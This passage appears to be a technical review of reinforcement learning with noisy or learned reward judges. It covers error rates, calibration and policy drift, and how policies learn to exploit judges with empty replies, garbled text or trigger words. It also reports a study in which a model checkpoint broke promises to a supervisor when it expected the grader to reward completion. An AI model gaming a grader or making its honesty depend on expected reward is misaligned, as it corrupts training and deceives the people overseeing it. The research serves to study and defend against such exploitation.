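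Rad and colleagues also derive the earlier rule that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. In their model, noise that leaves J positive slows learning, sometimes greatly, but does not change where it ends. Late in training, the remaining errors fall in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them, where t is the training time. With false negatives, halving the errors therefore requires doubling the total training time instead of extending it by 41%. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with GRPO, its accuracy on held-out tasks rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

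This basic model has no KL penalty. With a penalty, noise also affects the final policy, because the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β) instead of e^(1/β). At HuatuoGPT-o1's β of 0.03, a J of 0.75 still gives a factor of e^25, so the loss would be negligible.

Gupta and Joshi review a PPO test of this kind led by Lv. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), against 75.9% with accurate rewards. With half flipped, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula gives the average direction of the updates, and the noise around that average evidently makes training fail for some models.

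### Errors tied to recognisable kinds of answer

The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, which is rarely true of real judges. A classifier judge always gives the same score to the same input, so it repeats a mistake whenever the same answer comes up.

Suppose again that the question is about the pain and fever drug, and that 60% of the policy's answers are correct and 2% are "aspirin". The judge rejects a random fifth of the correct answers, always accepts "aspirin" and rejects every other wrong answer. Since "aspirin" makes up 5% of the wrong answers, FP is 5%, FN is 20% and J is 0.75, as before. But a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and "aspirin" earns 1, so the policy with the highest reward answers "aspirin" every time and is never right. As "aspirin" becomes more common among the wrong answers, FP rises from 5% towards 100% and J falls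 from 0.75 towards −0.2. The formula holds at each moment, but the rates in it change with the policy, so you can't predict the outcome from rates measured before training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with patterned ones by deliberately adding each kind to a checker that was always right. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. The models started with accuracies of about 21% and 16%. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

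| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
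| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5, so "delay" understates the effect on OLMo after a fixed number of steps. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. Even when the checker rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

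Patterned false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned the reward by about step 50, so the reward no longer pushed the policy toward exact answers. The two trigger words show that the type of answer wrongly rewarded matters too. Responses that opened with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, so rewarding the word stalled progress without undoing it. Responses with "python" contained made-up code and an arbitrary number presented as its output, so rewarding them trained the policy to stop doing the arithmetic.

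Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that an error-free checker would give to responses containing the trigger. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared, because accurate rewards on other answers made them even rarer.

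A lower error rate can also give a worse result. A checker that accepted approximations on only one side of the true value made fewer errors than the two-sided version, but both models did worse with it, OLMo especially, probably because one-sided errors push all estimates in the same direction. Repeats with three random seeds and a run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses. However, these were artificial errors on arithmetic, and a real judge may make several kinds of mistake at once.

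The judge's errors on different questions also interact, because one set of model weights produces all the answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits. For each of the 64 problems, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong one. They kept this error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training reduced wrong answers' share of the probability the model gave to accepted answers from 12.8% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, that share averaged 16.0% after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% when the wrong answers were different.

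This happens because each problem on which the checker accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and each rejection lowers it on every problem. The effect disappeared when every problem had its own parameters. The ten runs with a fully shared error ranged from 2% to 56%, and their median was below the starting value, so the average overstates the typical result. But Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors could produce policies whose accuracy differed by up to 38 points. A judge that wrongly accepts "aspirin" on hundreds of questions needs fixing before one that makes hundreds of unrelated mistakes.

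### Correcting for known error rates

If FP and FN are known and the errors are random, a program can reverse the formula. It replaces each verdict v, which is 0 or 1, with

(v − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.27 for an accepted answer and −0.07 for a rejected one. Averaged over the judge's errors, correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The correction also divides the noise by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so it works badly when J is small because the noise is amplified. Since the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, normalising the advantages afterwards would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi note that published versions apply it after normalisation.

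Two studies tested ways to correct rewards for a checker's errors. One, led by Cai, also tests a method that needs only the false-negative rate, which the program estimates during training by sending about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small judge. With artificial false negatives that depended on format, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, corrections gained between 1.2 and 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. The other study, led by El Mansouri, estimated the error rates of real reward models from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

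These corrections don't solve the "aspirin" problem. Both assume one error rate for all wrong answers and another for all correct ones, and neither study tested its correction on false positives that a policy could learn to trigger. In a further study that Gupta and Joshi review, the errors in the reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, and the correction failed even with the true error rates.

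Estimating the rates also takes labels from outside the training loop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients can't show whether a judge is accepting wrong answers, because the judge would give the same verdicts and training would produce the same record even if some of the accepted answers were wrong.

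The reward can therefore rise without the model improving. If the judge accepts 50% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, 45% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If the judge then accepts 60% of answers but 30% of those are wrong, that share falls to 42%. Moya and colleagues use correctness labels on a sample of answers to adjust the updates, and in an experiment with a language model this reversed a fall in correctness. Even 100 answers labelled as wrong are enough to estimate a 5% false-positive rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

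### The untuned 7B judge

The worst failure of a soft reward came when Su and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the judge. The table compares the exam-question accuracy of the resulting policies with that of policies trained on the 72B judge's soft rewards. Before training, the policy's accuracy was 15.0%.

| Training method | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
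| REINFORCE | 10.9% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 0.3% | 30.6% |
| GRPO | 27.1% | 27.0% |

Su and colleagues suggest that small models often give correct answers probabilities that are too low, which makes the reward noisy or uninformative even if their yes-or-no verdicts would be accurate. They publish no calibration measurements for the 7B judge, so we can only check whether this explanation fits the results.

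Underconfidence alone should not make a policy worse than it was at the start. If the judge scored every answer at a tenth of its true probability, correct answers would still get the highest rewards, and the Adam optimiser would restore most of the lost step size. Low scores make the KL penalty relatively stronger, but the penalty only pulls the policy back towards its starting accuracy of 15%. With the paper's listed β of 0.01, the best policy would still raise the chance of a correct answer from 15% to about 30%, even if correct answers scored only 0.010 and wrong ones 0.001.

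The 7B judge must have ranked answers to the same question reasonably well, at least in the GRPO run. If its scores had been mostly noise, GRPO would have magnified that noise, and random updates can damage a policy. Instead, GRPO did as well with the 7B judge as with the 72B one. An inaccurate judge can also damage a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training.

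A more plausible explanation is that the judge's scale varied between questions. Under REINFORCE and RLOO, a question with scores between 0 and 0.5 has about fifty times as much influence as one with scores between 0 and 0.01. If the judge was underconfident on most questions but scored wrong answers too high on a few, those few would dominate training. GRPO gives all questions a similar weight, which would explain why it avoided the problem. This is a guess, and the RLOO run may have become unstable for some other reason. Training on the 7B judge's hard verdicts would test the explanation directly, since Su and colleagues think those verdicts might be accurate, but they report no such run. Elsewhere, they put the 72B judge's advantage over the 7B judge at 3.5%, which matches none of the three comparisons.

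### Calibrating a judge that sees no reference answer

Agnihotri and Kapoor tried to fix the probabilities before training. Their judge, as mentioned earlier, works without a reference answer. They ask it twice whether each response is correct, with the two options in opposite orders, and average the results to reduce the judge's bias towards one position. They then apply a two-parameter correction known as Platt scaling:

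r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting the formula to 1,024 labelled answers gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.36, so the raw judge was overconfident on these answers. Fitting the same formula to the ordinary output probabilities for the verdict tokens from the 27-billion-parameter model on which the judge is based gave a = 0.718 and b = −0.799, which turns 0.80 into 0.55.

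They froze both corrections and used each judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. A checker with the reference answers labelled all 25,600 responses in each run, but its labels didn't affect the reward. The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary readout. This is good evidence that calibration can hold under some change of policy, since the labelled answers used for calibration came from four other models.

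The effect on the trained policy is much less certain. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the ordinary one. The difference of 1.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. Better calibration had limited room to help, because in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Training with a reward based on the reference answers reached 76.9%, so the calibrated judge nearly matched it on this data without access to those answers.

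The judge was poorly calibrated on harder questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It gave 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5. The policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with reference answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

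A change in the share of correct answers would explain much of this. In the data used to fit the correction, 36% of answers were correct. If that share falls to 17% and the judge otherwise behaves the same, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct fall to 36% of their former value, so an answer scored 0.50 has a 27% chance of being right. The same reasoning explains why the judge was slightly underconfident in the main experiment, where the policy solved most of the questions.

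Agnihotri and Kapoor also blame overconfidence for the small difference in reward on hard problems, where correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. But this run also gave partial credit for the steps before a response's first error. If the judge's probabilities alone had averaged 0.41 on wrong answers, the overall average would have been at least 0.34, not 0.28. So part of the small difference comes from the design of the reward.

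### When the policy moves away from the judge's training data

A judge learns from one set of answers and then scores another. As training proceeds, the policy may get more questions right, solve harder ones or adopt a new style, and each change can make the judge's probabilities less accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They caution that this loss of accuracy during training is still a hypothesis for judges with reference answers. A judge's accuracy may well depend less on who wrote the answers when it compares two short ones than when it assesses a full solution.

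The clearest attempt to correct drift during PPO comes from work on reward models of human preferences. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of answers from the starting policy. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best on the kinds of answers it has the most data for. PPO then moves the policy away from those answers, a problem that more labels on the starting policy's answers wouldn't fix.

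The method pauses PPO and retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs. Each pair is weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, so pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy count for more. The method also resets the value model and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

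One experiment on summarizing online posts tested whether retraining the reward model improves PPO, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the larger model scored ordinary PPO's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model once raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, so the improvement over ordinary PPO is probably real.

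In a separate comparison with one run each, however, about two thirds of the total gain came without retraining the reward model. PPO scored 59.6%, and changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The weights were also very weak in practice, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that had become a million times as likely would count only about 1.4% more.

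A correctness judge is simpler to fix, because a stored reference answer makes new labels cheap. A developer can take a few hundred of the policy's latest answers, have people or a stronger model compare them with the references, and refit the two calibration parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 new labels to reduce their judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 on a fixed set of programming answers, but they haven't tried this during training.

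## How do models learn to exploit a judge, and what prevents it?

In the experiments with trigger words and shared wrong answers, researchers chose the checker's errors in advance. Nobody knows all the errors of a real judge, but a policy can find them through trial and error alone. Sampling eventually produces a wrong answer that the judge accepts. The ordinary PPO update then makes that answer more common, and the policy is rewarded again each time it repeats it.

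### How an exploit takes hold

Exploits tend to grow first on questions the policy can't solve, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts there gets much more reward than expected and so has a large advantage. With GRPO, one accepted answer in a group with seven rejected ones has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. On a question the policy nearly always answers correctly, an accepted wrong answer gets no more reward than expected, so its advantage is close to zero.

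A judge may accept some replies, such as one with no content or a string of garbled text, regardless of the question or the reference answer. The policy can then learn to give these replies on hard questions and start giving them on easy ones too, because the same weights produce every answer.

This search also explains why a judge's accuracy on a test set can be a poor guide to its performance in training. Suppose 0.01% of a policy's answers are a kind of junk that the judge always accepts. A test set of 2,000 answers has an 18% chance of containing one, while a training batch of 8,192 has a 56% chance, and after ten batches the policy has almost certainly produced one. Even if one does appear in the test set, it barely changes the judge's measured accuracy.

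### A judge that did better on the test and worse in training

Huang and colleagues documented this exploitation in detail with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge they fine-tuned on GPT-4o's verdicts. On mathematical answers that rule-based checking had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They then ran the judge after the Hugging Face checker and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

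At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training questions, and GPT-4o, which played no part in the reward, scored the answers to check whether the reward still tracked correctness. On the DeepscaleR questions, the training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged while GPT-4o's score did not. Towards the end, GPT-4o's score fell steeply and accuracy on the mathematics tests collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol in place of an answer or a long stretch of meaningless text.

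The same thing happened on two other sets of questions. The table compares the best checkpoint from each run, so the final models were worse than the last column suggests.

| Training questions | Rewards diverged after | Accuracy with rules alone | Accuracy with the fine-tuned judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | About 450 steps | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | About 400 steps | 58.7% | 55.5% |
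| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | About 200 steps | 41.4% | 35.9% |

On the science questions, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's score reached about 0.2, and even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are more accurate on tests but easier to exploit. However, their evidence from training comes from one judge. The policy didn't exploit the version of that judge without fine-tuning, but it also didn't exploit general-verifier or xVerify-3B, which are both fine-tuned and more accurate. The runs therefore show that an accurate judge can still be exploited, but not that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit.

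They also tested the judges directly by pairing 471 questions with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Across six representative kinds, the judge without fine-tuning accepted between 5% and 26% of the answers, and the fine-tuned judge accepted between 11% and 35%. Fine-tuning made the judge more vulnerable to five of the six kinds. It lowered the acceptance rate for garbled text from 20.8% to 10.6%, but garbled text was one of the two exploits that the policy found. A low average acceptance rate gives little protection, because training reinforces the particular variants that the judge accepts.

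General-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of one kind of deceptive answer, so it also had weaknesses that the policy didn't learn to exploit. For the judge without fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit its weaknesses. A run without reward hacking is therefore evidence about one policy over a limited time, and a stronger policy might still learn to exploit the same judge.

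All these runs used a hybrid checker, whose rules can't stop the judge from accepting a bad answer. A lone symbol fails the rules, goes to the judge and earns the full reward if the judge accepts it. An extra check can block exploits only if it can overrule the judge's acceptance. The Hugging Face checker can't serve as that check, because giving it a veto would bring back all the false negatives that the judge was meant to correct.

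### Judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run. The run used REINFORCE to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge that could see the reference answer. The policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the finished policy's responses were the same short phrase, which introduced some reasoning but gave none. Most of the rest were variations on it. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

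The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was far too weak to prevent this. If a policy always gives one fixed reply, its divergence from the starting model is −log of the probability that the starting model gave that reply. If that probability was one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 and the penalty is 0.14, compared with a reward of about 0.9, ignoring the program's normalisation of rewards. The penalty adds up over tokens, so a short reply can earn the reward with little penalty.

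Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten replies that contained no answer, only punctuation or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. They paired these replies with questions from five test sets, and every acceptance was a false positive. They also measured each judge's accuracy on the standard split of VerifyBench, and the table shows both results.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Content-free replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one test set |
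|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| RM-7B | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and RM-7B score within a point of each other on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts about 60 times as many empty replies. VerifyBench consists of real attempts at the questions, so it hardly tests this weakness. Average acceptance rates also hide large differences between replies. General-verifier almost always rejects some of the ten replies but accepts others most of the time, and a policy can exploit it by finding just one that it usually accepts.

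Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher model for RM-7B, directly provided the training rewards for some of Su and colleagues' policies, and graded the policies' test answers. It accepts 51% of content-free replies on that set of exam questions, but the policies scored only about 30%, so a complete collapse like the one above can't explain their results. Exploitation on a smaller scale remains possible.

Larger judges aren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's (κ = 0.10). The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the reply.

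### Does training amplify exploits or only inherit them?

One view is that a policy gets its exploits from the starting model, which already gives some wrong answers that the judge accepts. Training then makes all accepted answers more common without favouring the wrong ones. As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty behaves exactly this way, because the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers never changes. The other view is that training amplifies exploits until they displace correct answers.

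*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found evidence that a code-writing model's wrong programs that pass the tests are inherited from the untrained model rather than learned during training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran training five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps per run, and registered the main comparisons in advance. Wrong programs that passed the original tests were as common in the first few steps as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In two other small models, the share of such programs also stayed flat or declined. Using the larger set of tests improved final accuracy by only 0.2 points.

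Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that training amplified a model's exploitation of a checker. Their task asks for a rule that explains why some trains in a list travel east and others west. The checker tests only whether the response assigns the right direction to each listed train, so a response that names the eastbound trains one by one passes without any rule. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so such lists fail. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model once with each checker. In the run with the lenient checker, the two checkers' scores matched until about step 250, then diverged to a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. A single run with each checker can't show how often this happens, but a tendency inherited from before this training would not by itself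 produce a gap that opens halfway through.

Both studies used programs as checkers, so neither tells us directly about learned judges. Two theoretical papers try to identify what decides the outcome.

Moya and colleagues consider a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The answers fall into three groups: correct (C), wrong but accepted (H) and rejected (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its total probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that group more likely. With very small updates, q grows when

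(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common exploits contribute more to each update. Exploits therefore spread more easily as they become more common.

The simplest case is one question with three possible answers and a separate logit for each. The first term is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0, or q > 0.5. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts "aspirin", which the policy answers 10% of the time. If the policy gives the correct answer, "acetaminophen", 30% of the time, q is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and training raises the probability of the correct answer relative to "aspirin". If it gives the correct answer only 1% of the time, q is 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.91,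 and training raises the probability of "aspirin" relative to the correct answer. Training favors whichever accepted answer is more common, so exploits start on hard questions, where the policy rarely answers correctly.

Exploits can start out rarer and still spread when answers share parameters. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50%, it declined throughout.

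Li and colleagues look at how different questions influence each other. In their tiny multiplication model, described earlier, training suppressed wrong answers that the checker accepted on one problem but not a wrong answer that it accepted on all 64. A short calculation shows why. Let u be the fraction of questions on which the judge accepts a particular wrong answer, and V the policy's overall acceptance rate. The wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the judge accepts it and −V where the judge rejects it. If the policy gives it equally often on every question, the average advantage is

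u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

An answer that the judge accepts on 40% of questions therefore becomes more likely while the policy's acceptance rate is below 40%, and less likely once the rate is above that. An empty reply that the judge accepts on 90% of questions can keep becoming more likely until the acceptance rate reaches 90%, which is about where Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy ended up.

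This calculation leaves out much of what happens in a real model, but Li and colleagues' experiments follow the same trend. With GRPO, wrong answers' share of the probability given to accepted answers fell by 10 points when each error was specific to one problem and rose by 66 points when all problems shared the same error. The share began to rise instead of fall when about 27% of problems shared the error, but the exact threshold isn't reliable because it depends on the optimiser and its step size.

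Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. Each of Zhang's wrong programs applies to only one task, so training on other tasks doesn't reinforce it. But listing the trains works on every one of Helff and colleagues' tasks. Li and colleagues haven't tested this explanation on a full-sized language model. If it is right, learned judges are at particular risk, because they can accept the same content-free reply as correct on nearly every task.

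### When a model responds to its grader

In all these cases, the policy could have found the exploit by chance. A model that has learned about graders in general could also adjust its answers to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) measured this tendency at different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training.

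In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 24% when it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

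Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack its reward had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had learned from any documents as it did after learning from those about a grader that rewards completion, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. In the experiment, its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to earn a reward. The tasks didn't involve a correctness judge, but a policy with this tendency could adjust its honesty in the same way for any judge it can predict. It might also behave well on the answers it expects someone to audit.

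### Would the same happen with PPO?

None of the runs that exploited a learned judge used PPO. Huang and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty, and Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run used REINFORCE with one. Zhang and Moya and colleagues also used GRPO, and Li and colleagues used it along with simpler methods. Applying these results to PPO is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the judge's false acceptances are already in the reward when any of these algorithms receives it.

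PPO's clipping is unlikely to do much to prevent exploits. Huang and colleagues' program made several updates per batch and clipped the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28, so clipping could take effect, but the exploits still spread. As shown earlier, a KL penalty of the usual size is also too weak to prevent them.

A much stronger penalty can also do harm. In one case, Li and colleagues' tiny model suppressed isolated errors without help, but raising β to 0.3 stopped it from doing so and reduced its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

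PPO differs from GRPO here mainly in its value model. On a question that the policy almost never gets right, the value model predicts a reward near 0, so an accepted exploit has an advantage near +1. If the advantages in the batch have a standard deviation of 0.49, as in the earlier example, this becomes about +2.0 after normalisation, compared with +2.65 for GRPO. Once the exploit is common, the value model learns to predict its reward and the advantage shrinks. PPO might therefore be somewhat slower to adopt an exploit, but it has no mechanism for detecting one. Training a policy with PPO on a judge that GRPO has already exploited would test this directly.

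### Building a more robust judge

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding examples of empty answers to the judge's training data. They began with the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had used for RM-7B. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving anything. They labelled these fragments incorrect and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the combined data.

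The new judge accepted 0.1% of the content-free replies on average, compared with 1.1% for RM-7B. Its highest rate for any reply on any test set was 2.9%, compared with 11.5% for RM-7B. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases. Most of the reduction, however, came from training on the ordinary verdicts, which lowered the average rate from 12.6% for the untuned model to 1.1% for RM-7B.

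The added examples did little harm to the judge's accuracy. Its score on VerifyBench fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, or 11 answers out of 2,000, and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder split. Agreement with people was about the same (κ = 0.90 against 0.91). However, these tests all used fixed replies, and a policy in training could search for exploits that neither the training data nor the tests cover.

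Classifier judges have done well against such a search. xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six kinds of deceptive answer that Huang and colleagues report. When they used it in training, the gap between its reward and GPT-4o's score never exceeded 0.004, or four answers in 1,000, and didn't grow over 550 steps. They attribute this to the fact that a classifier judge writes no intermediate text that a deceptive answer could steer, and to its training, which focuses on telling right answers from wrong ones.

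Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that direct verdicts alone aren't enough to prevent exploitation. Their Qwen2.5-72B judge also gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and it accepted two thirds of the empty replies. xVerify, RM-7B and the judge with added negatives all give direct verdicts and were trained on at least tens of thousands of labelled examples. Direct verdicts lose some accuracy on answers that need working out, where general-verifier, which reasons first, did better than xVerify-3B. The evidence from training also comes from a single run.

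Another option is to add checks that can overrule the judge. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared a judge alone with a system that combined a judge with exact matching, timing rules and anti-hacking checks. On 450 labelled runs from *Gaia2*, a benchmark for AI agents, they found that the combined system had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for the judge alone. They didn't measure each check separately.

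### Changing the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a judge can change what it reads or how it reaches a verdict. Zhao and colleagues hid the question, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. Separately, they asked the judge to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows the average share of content-free replies that each version accepted.

| Test set | 72B, standard | 72B, question hidden | 72B, reasoning and voting | 7B, standard | 7B, question hidden | 7B, reasoning and voting |
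|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Hiding the question helped in every case and almost eliminated the problem in mathematics for the larger model. This fits the idea that large judges solve the question themselves, which they can't do without seeing it. Hiding the question may also explain why Qwen2.5-72B looked much safer in tests by Huang and colleagues, where it accepted only about 1% of deceptive answers. Their standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

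A judge needs to see the question to make some comparisons, such as 45° with π/4. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding the question from the judge for mathematics but urge caution in other domains. They don't report how many correct answers the judge rejects as a result, so a developer would need to measure that before hiding the question.

Reasoning and voting had no consistent effect. They cut the larger judge's errors on exam questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the smaller judge's errors on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%. Two Llama judges mostly improved in mathematics as well as on general questions.

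Majority voting over a judge's verdicts can remove only errors that vary between samples. If a judge wrongly accepts a reply 20% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts the reply only 6% of the time. But if the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time, the majority accepts it 99% of the time. Voting makes a judge's most consistent mistakes even more consistent, and a policy is most likely to exploit those mistakes.

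A judge that reasons can solve the question itself, find that its own solution matches the reference and declare the submitted answer correct. The results for mathematics fit this explanation. With reasoning and voting, both Qwen judges made the most errors on school mathematics, which they can solve easily, and the fewest on competition problems. However, Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so their results don't separate the two effects.

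### Catching exploitation early

Developers can look for a checker's weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, or feeding a checker many unusual inputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. It applies fuzzing to program-based checkers for code and tool use. Developers can test a learned judge for similar weaknesses with deceptive answers like those of Huang and colleagues.

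A small audit before training can help predict which tasks a model will exploit. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. Tasks with more of these solutions tended to be the ones where wrong programs later earned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such an audit can't reveal exploits that the starting model doesn't yet produce. Similarly, a fixed list of deceptive answers doesn't cover new ones, and Zhao and colleagues easily found new phrases that GPT-4o accepted.

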